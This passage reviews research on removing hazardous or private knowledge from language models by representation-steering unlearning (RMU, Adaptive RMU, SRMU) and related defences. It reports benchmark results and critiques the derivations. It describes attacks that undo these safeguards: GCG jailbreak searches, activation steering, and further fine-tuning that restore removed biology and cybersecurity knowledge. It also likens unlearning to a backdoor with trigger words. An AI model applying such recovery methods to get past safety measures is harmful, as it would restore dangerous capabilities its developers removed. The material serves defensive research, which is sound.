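Dang and colleagues also tested whether Adaptive RMU works on knowledge less specialised than the material in WMDP. They tried to remove economics, law and physics from Zephyr-7B, using forget sets that Li and colleagues had released. They measured forgetting on two MMLU subjects in each field, such as high school microeconomics and professional law, and retention on the other MMLU subjects.

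At layer 7, accuracy fell from 58.0% to 27.0% on economics, from 55.6% to 26.4% on law and from 38.5% to 23.8% on physics. But accuracy on the other subjects also fell, from 58.9% to 39.4%. This loss is too large to come only from closely related subjects, because even if every affected subject fell to chance, more than half of the remaining material would have to be affected.

Choosing another layer did not solve the problem. Eight layers brought all three fields below 30%, and the best of them, layer 6, kept 45.2% on the other subjects. The retain set was Wikitext here too, so using Wikitext does not by itself protect knowledge outside the forget set. One plausible reason the WMDP results were better is that hazardous biology and hacking texts contain more distinctive words, which the model can more easily separate from everything else.

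### Retain texts from the same field

Dang and colleagues also applied Adaptive RMU to Zephyr-7B using the harmless biology and programming texts that Li and colleagues had rejected as a retain set for RMU.

At 26 of the 29 layers, biology accuracy never fell below 62.0%. Unlearning at the other three layers made the model forget biology, but also damaged the whole model. Biology accuracy fell to 28.1% and MMLU to 30.1% at layer 6, to 49.9% and 38.3% at layer 8, and to 29.6% and 29.3% at layer 10.

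Dang and colleagues attribute the failure to overlap between the retain and forget texts. They sampled 1,000 documents from each set and measured how many of the single tokens in a retain text, on average, also occur in a forget text. They did the same for pairs of neighbouring tokens.

| Overlap between forget and retain sets | Single tokens (%) | Pairs of tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 20.8 | 5.5 |
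| Cybersecurity | 27.5 | 12.3 |

The forget loss moves the representation of a shared word towards the random target, while the retain loss holds it in place. With a retain weight of 1200, the retain loss usually outweighs the forget loss. This explanation is reasonable, but the overlap figures are weak evidence for it. Any two English texts share words such as "the" and "of", and the paper gives no comparable figures for Wikitext. Cybersecurity also had more overlap than biology, yet at layer 7 cybersecurity accuracy fell from 43.5% to 33.3%, while biology accuracy fell by only 1.1 points.

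Chen and colleagues designed their method, Selective Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (SRMU), for this situation. The targets in RMU and Adaptive RMU don't depend on which numbers in a representation matter for hazardous texts. SRMU gives each number an importance weight. In the version that worked best, the weight is log(1 + f/r), where f is the number's average value on the forget set and r is its average on the retain set. SRMU then divides the weights by the largest, multiplies each by a random sign (+1 or −1), and scales the result by a coefficient to get the target.

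Suppose one number averages 0.9 on forget texts and 0.1 on retain texts, while another averages 0.5 on both. Their weights are log 10 = 2.30 and log 2 = 0.69. If 2.30 is the largest weight, dividing both by it gives 1 and 0.30, and multiplying by a coefficient of 10 gives targets of 10 and 3, each with a random sign. The number that is much higher on hazardous text therefore gets a much larger target.

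A low weight sets a number's target near zero, not at its original value, so it doesn't preserve the number. In practice this seems to do little harm. When Chen and colleagues set the whole target to zero, average WMDP accuracy fell only from 54.8% to 53.9%, and MMLU hardly changed. This result is also consistent with RMU's failure at layers where its target is shorter than the representation, since a target of zero only trains the model to shorten its representations.

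With retain texts from the same field, the three methods gave these results:

| Zephyr-7B | WMDP-Biology (%) | WMDP-Cyber (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.7 | 44.8 | 58.5 |
| RMU | 48.5 | 41.1 | 51.9 |
| Adaptive RMU | 49.3 | 37.7 | 51.2 |
| SRMU | 38.3 | 37.1 | 52.5 |

Tuning helped Adaptive RMU remove some knowledge but lowered its MMLU score by 7 points. SRMU did better, although almost all of its advantage over Adaptive RMU was in biology, and its biology score was still 13 points above chance. With Wikitext as the retain set, SRMU's average WMDP accuracy was 27.2%, between Adaptive RMU's 26.0% and RMU's 28.4%, and its MMLU score was the highest of the three at 57.1%.

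### Memorised documents and personal data

The SemEval-2025 entry by Dosajh and Sanghi had more success with a retain set close to the forget set. Both sets came from the competition and contained the same kinds of text. The organisers had trained the models to memorise these texts. This may make the texts easier to separate than two parts of one scientific field.

The competition's task score, between 0 and 1, is higher when a model reproduces the retain texts and fails to reproduce the forget texts. On the 1-billion-parameter model, Adaptive RMU reached its highest task score, 0.637, at layers 5–7 (counting from 0). MMLU accuracy was at chance level for every set of layers, between 22.9% and 26.5%, so these runs cannot show how much general knowledge the method preserves.

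Unlearning at layers 12–14 made it much harder to tell which texts had been in the training data than unlearning at layers 5–7 did (privacy scores of 0.835 and 0.357), but the model was slightly worse at forgetting some texts while reproducing others (task scores of 0.565 and 0.637). These results support a narrower claim than Dosajh and Sanghi's conclusion that facts such as phone numbers and addresses are easier to remove from later layers than from earlier ones. The scores also combine all three kinds of text, so they do not show how well the model forgot personal details in particular.

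On the 7-billion-parameter model, Adaptive RMU scored 0.376 overall. Gradient ascent, which trains the model to give the forget texts low probability, scored 0.394, but its MMLU accuracy fell below the competition's minimum of 37.1%. Adaptive RMU met the minimum with an MMLU accuracy of 48.5%, though its task score was only 0.387. The paper lists a privacy score of 0.872 for this model, which cannot be right if the overall score is the average of the three parts, as the competition's rules state. An overall score of 0.376 implies a privacy score of about 0.256. If that figure is correct, the privacy advantage of later layers did not carry over to the larger model.

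## How robust the unlearned models are

An unlearned model can have two weaknesses that ordinary WMDP and MMLU scores do not reveal. Someone may be able to recover the knowledge that the developers tried to remove, and the model may fail on a harmless question that contains a word typical of the forget set. The group behind Adaptive RMU first studied recovery by analyzing RMU mathematically, and later tested both weaknesses in experiments.

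### Output scores after steering

Dang and colleagues start from the assumption behind their formula for c, that RMU sends all forget-set texts to almost the same vector at the unlearn layer, and apply it to every token:

h(x_i) = c·u + ε

Here x_i is the i-th token, and each number in the small error ε follows a normal distribution with mean zero and variance η.

The later layers, written g, transform this vector, and a matrix W converts the result into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Because ε is small, a linear approximation gives

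scores ≈ W·g(c·u) + W·J·ε

where J is the Jacobian of g at c·u. The first term is the same for every hazardous text, because c and u are fixed. The second multiplies normally distributed noise by a fixed matrix, which gives another normal distribution. The scores are therefore normally distributed around W·g(c·u), with covariance η·(WJ)(WJ)ᵀ. If one token's score rises by 3 for each unit of noise in a single coordinate and ignores the others, a noise variance of 0.01 gives that score a variance of 9 × 0.01 = 0.09.

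Under this assumption, the content of a hazardous text has almost no influence on the scores, so the model cannot use it to find the right answer. Dang and colleagues also expect the model to have low confidence in its output, but the derivation doesn't imply this. The fixed term could give one token a far higher score than the rest, which would make the model confident in that token. They add that a larger c could make the scores more random, because the variance of c·u grows with c². But u stays fixed once training begins, so c·u does not vary from text to text.

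To measure confidence, the researchers gave the original and RMU versions of Zephyr-7B the 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions in WMDP. Each model generated 30 tokens per question, always choosing the token with the highest score, and the researchers recorded that score. The RMU model's scores tended to be lower than the original model's, varied less, and were roughly normally distributed.

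The narrower spread fits the assumption that hazardous inputs end up near the same point. The lower scores are weaker evidence of low confidence, because a token's probability depends on its score relative to the others. Subtracting 5 from every score wouldn't change the probabilities.

### Why jailbreak searches may get little signal

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) is an automated jailbreak that adds text to a harmful request and repeatedly adjusts it, using the model's gradients to estimate which changes would make a harmful answer more likely. Dang and colleagues argue that RMU makes these estimates almost useless. If every version of the prompt leads to nearly the same vector c·u, changing a word hardly affects the later layers. The gradients are then close to zero, and GCG cannot use them to find changes that would help.

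The argument has two gaps. First, a small error can still have a large gradient if it changes quickly with the input. For example, the function 0.01·sin(1000x) never exceeds 0.01, but its slope reaches 10. Second, the steering assumption covers only forget-set texts, whereas an attacker looks for prompts that the model handles differently from those texts.

Dang and colleagues relied on a qualitative trial in the WMDP paper, in which RMU models had resisted the GCG attack. They ran no new attack to test the argument.

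### Whether the argument applies to Adaptive RMU

The analysis concerns RMU, which has the same target for every prompt. Adaptive RMU's target has a fixed direction, but its length depends on the prompt's norm in the frozen model. If β is 5, changing one word might raise that norm from 2 to 2.1 and so lengthen the target from 10 to 10.5. We can infer that a gradient-based search should get some signal from Adaptive RMU even if training reached every target exactly. The signal would be weak if hazardous prompts all had similar norms.

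Later experiments are consistent with this inference. Dang and colleagues ran a strengthened version of GCG against Zephyr-7B models, with layer 7 as the unlearn layer and a β of 3 for Adaptive RMU.

| Zephyr-7B | Biology before search (%) | Biology after search (%) | Cyber before search (%) | Cyber after search (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.0 | 30.9 | 28.6 | 30.4 |
| Adaptive RMU | 29.4 | 43.9 | 27.9 | 32.6 |

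The original model scored 64.5% on biology, so the search restored about 41% of the accuracy that Adaptive RMU had removed, compared with 8% for RMU. A search based on cybersecurity texts instead of biology texts also raised Adaptive RMU's biology score, to 41.3%, and left RMU's at 27.4%. Adaptive RMU was easier to attack in these tests, but the tests do not show that its varying target length was the cause.

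Neither method withstood every attack. A technique that alters the model's internal activations raised biology accuracy to 64.0% for RMU and 64.8% for Adaptive RMU, about the same as the original model's accuracy. The researchers assumed that the attacker also had the original model, in which case the attacker would not need to recover the knowledge. Still, the result suggests that both methods hid the knowledge but left most of it in the weights.

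### One word in a harmless question

The same study tested how unlearned models handle harmless questions that contain a forget-token. Dang and colleagues took MMLU questions and replaced one randomly chosen wrong answer with "SARS-CoV-2", a common term in the WMDP forget texts. Replacing a wrong answer should not have made the questions harder, and the original Zephyr-7B did slightly better on the altered questions.

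They compared RMU and Adaptive RMU with six preference-optimisation methods, which train a model to treat the forget texts as bad answers.

| Zephyr-7B | WMDP (%) | MMLU (%) | MMLU with forget-token (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54.4 | 58.4 | 59.8 |
| RMU | 28.2 | 56.8 | 47.3 |
| Adaptive RMU | 28.6 | 56.7 | 43.3 |
| Preference optimisation (average of six) | 26.7 | 55.2 | 33.8 |

Dang and colleagues report the loss as a percentage of the original model's accuracy on the altered questions: 19.0% for RMU, 30.2% for Adaptive RMU and 43.3% on average for preference optimisation. The accuracies in the table give slightly different losses for RMU (20.9%) and Adaptive RMU (27.6%), but the ranking is the same. RMU and Adaptive RMU differ by only 0.1 points on ordinary MMLU, so the standard test does not show that Adaptive RMU is less robust.

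The damage can be much worse on other models. With RMU, the forget-token reduced Llama-3-8B's accuracy from 60.3% to 34.4% and Mistral-7B's from 58.2% to 27.2%, close to random guessing. The researchers did not run Adaptive RMU on these two models.

Longer phrases from the forget set also lowered accuracy more. Adaptive RMU's accuracy on Zephyr-7B was 49.3% with two-word phrases and 39.8% with sixteen-word phrases. The weakness does not seem to extend to every kind of altered question. Adaptive RMU scored at most 3.1 points below the original model when questions were altered with misspellings or synonyms.

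Accuracy on questions with a forget-token tended to fall as β rose. The researchers attribute this to noise that the forget-token adds to the question's representation, which grows with a longer target. They used β = 3 in the main comparison, so the β = 5 used in the original Adaptive RMU experiments would probably lower accuracy further.

They recommend unlearning at early layers, because later layers need longer targets. This weakens the main argument for Adaptive RMU, that it works at more layers. But they varied β only at layer 7. Representations at later layers are longer, so a target that is too long for layer 7 may do less harm at those layers.

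### How preference optimisation compares with steering

Preference optimisation works on the model's output probabilities and does not set a target for its representations. In Negative Preference Optimisation (NPO), the loss for a forget text is

L = −(2/τ) · log σ(−τ · log(p / p_frozen))

where p is the probability that the model being trained gives to the text, p_frozen is the frozen model's probability for it, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant τ is 0.1 in these experiments. Reducing p reduces the loss, but the pressure to continue weakens as p falls. If the pressure is 1 at the start, it is 0.54 when log p has fallen by 10 and 0.09 when it has fallen by 30. This makes training more stable than simply pushing the probability down at full strength.

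SimNPO removes the comparison with the frozen model and adjusts for the length of the text. Direct Preference Optimisation (DPO) also gives the model a preferred answer, such as "I don't know". Dang and colleagues combined each of the three methods with two retain losses to give the six variants.

They argue that steering and preference optimisation have the same basic effect, which is to raise the model's loss on forget texts. Suppose steering adds a small random vector v to a representation z. If v has mean zero and variance μ in every coordinate, the average loss becomes approximately

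ℓ(z) + (μ/2) · Tr(H)

where H is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives and Tr(H) is the sum of its diagonal entries. If the loss curves upwards around z, this sum is positive and the noise raises the average loss. For example, if ℓ(z) = z² and v is equally likely to be 0.1 or −0.1, the average loss rises by 0.01.

RMU does not meet these conditions, because it moves representations a long way and always towards the same target. The researchers' measurements are better evidence, as they show that steering generally raised the model's loss on WMDP questions. This suggests that the two approaches have a similar effect, although they may produce it through different changes inside the model.

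### Unlearning as a backdoor

Dang and colleagues explain the forget-token results by comparing unlearning to a backdoor attack. In such an attack, the attacker trains a model on altered examples so that it behaves normally until a trigger appears in the input. In their comparison, the forget set corresponds to the altered examples, the forget-tokens to the triggers, and the random target to the behaviour that the triggers produce. The retain loss works as a defence because it trains the model to behave normally on other text.

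The comparison explains why one irrelevant word can disrupt an answer. It also fits an experiment in which the researchers inserted pairs of words from the forget set into MMLU questions. Pairs that were closer in meaning to the document they came from disrupted the answers more. The attacks that restored WMDP accuracy are stronger evidence that the hazardous knowledge remains in the model. The forget-token results alone do not establish this, since a model that had lost the knowledge could also answer badly when these words appear.

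### Adding noise to the retain set

To make models less sensitive to forget-tokens, the same researchers proposed Random Noise Augmentation (RNA). It adds a random vector δ to the frozen model's representation of each retain text, so the retain loss becomes

α · mean over the retain set of ||h(x_R) − (h_frozen(x_R) + δ)||²

The method needs no extra pass through the model. The researchers tried ten noise levels for each steering method and fourteen for each preference-optimisation method, and reported the best one.

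RNA recovered 34.2% of the accuracy that RMU had lost to the forget-token and 81.7% of the accuracy that Adaptive RMU had lost. It raised Adaptive RMU's accuracy on the altered questions from 43.3% to 56.6%. It also slightly raised the model's WMDP accuracy, from 28.6% to 30.0%, and slightly lowered its ordinary MMLU accuracy, from 56.7% to 56.4%. Weight decay and dropout, two standard ways of reducing overfitting, lowered accuracy on the altered questions to 39.2% and 40.4%, respectively.

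RNA helped less when the questions contained phrases from the forget set. It raised Adaptive RMU's accuracy by 5.4 points with two-word phrases and 5.6 points with four-word phrases, but did not help RMU with either. For longer phrases, the published accuracies of Adaptive RMU with RNA are unreliable because they repeat the values for shorter phrases and do not match the gains printed beside them.

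The theory behind RNA gives only a weak guarantee. Dang and colleagues calculate the chance that the noise cancels or reverses the increase in loss caused by a forget-token. They model RNA as changing the loss by a further random amount that is equally likely to be positive or negative, so this chance is always below one half, however much noise they add.

It is also unclear why RNA works so well with Adaptive RMU. The noise has mean zero, so on average it only adds a constant to the retain loss and doesn't change the representation that minimises the loss. RNA may work because noisier gradients make the optimiser take smaller steps in a consistent direction, which would weaken the unlearning slightly. The small rise in WMDP accuracy is consistent with this explanation, and a comparison with Adaptive RMU models trained for fewer updates would help to test it.

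RNA has another drawback: models trained with it regained the removed knowledge faster during further training.

### Resistance to relearning

Further training can bring back much of the knowledge that RMU removed. This matters most for models with public weights, because their developers cannot control what others do with them.

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, attribute the problem to the directions in which unlearning changes representations. A few dominant directions account for most of the variation between forget-set representations. The researchers found that unlearning mainly changes the representations along these directions and that further training often reverses more than 90% of the change.

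They estimate the share of a change that further training reverses as

1 − exp(−a·s²·T)

where s² is the variance along a direction, T is the amount of further training and a is a positive constant. If a·s²·T is 3 for a dominant direction, training reverses 95% of the change. For a direction with a hundredth of the variance, it reverses only 3%. The formula comes from a linear approximation of training, so it is better as an explanation of the pattern than as a prediction of exact recovery.

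Their defence, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), removes the dominant directions from a representation before calculating the forget loss. They tested MCU on Llama-3.1-8B, alone and combined with Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR), an earlier technique that removes dominant directions from the weight updates.

| Llama-3.1-8B | Cyber after unlearning (%) | Cyber after further training (%) | Biology after unlearning (%) | Biology after further training (%) |
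|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7 | 54.6 | 26.7 | 49.8 |
| RMU + MCU | 28.8 | 53.9 | 28.0 | 48.7 |
| RMU + CIR | 28.0 | 50.5 | 27.9 | 47.6 |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 31.7 | 43.3 | 32.2 | 39.5 |

Adding MCU alone to RMU barely helped, but adding both MCU and CIR substantially reduced recovery of the unlearned knowledge and preserved much more general knowledge. In the biology experiment, MMLU accuracy was 63.5% with both techniques and 45.5% with RMU alone, compared with 65.1% for the original model.

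The best results came from a different forget loss, which trains the model's MLP outputs to be at right angles to their original values. Combined with CIR and MCU, this loss reached 31.6% on cybersecurity and 26.4% on biology after further training. RMU's loss may therefore limit how well these defences work.

A defence can also resist relearning by making a model hard to train on anything. *Not All Change Is Damage* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2026) introduces Update-Matched Unlearning (UMU), which is designed to avoid this. UMU simulates relearning and applies the resulting weight changes to both the protected model and an unprotected reference copy. It then trains the protected model to keep the chosen facts suppressed while matching the reference copy on retain texts. Because both models received the same changes, the matching does not penalise the protected model for ordinary learning.

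On TOFU, the benchmark about invented authors, further training brought the score for forgotten facts to 88.0 out of 100 with RMU alone and 52.3 with RMU and UMU together. On FaithUn, which uses facts about real people, the scores were 52.6 and 15.8. These results are for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. In the TOFU experiment, the model also learned a new news-classification task, reaching 84.0% accuracy with UMU and 79.7% without it, so the protection did not come from a general inability to learn.

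RMU was still a poor starting point on TOFU. NPO without UMU scored only 18.2 in the same relearning test, well below RMU with UMU. The main experiments on MCU and UMU use RMU, not Adaptive RMU, so they don't show whether either defence would work as well with targets of varying length.
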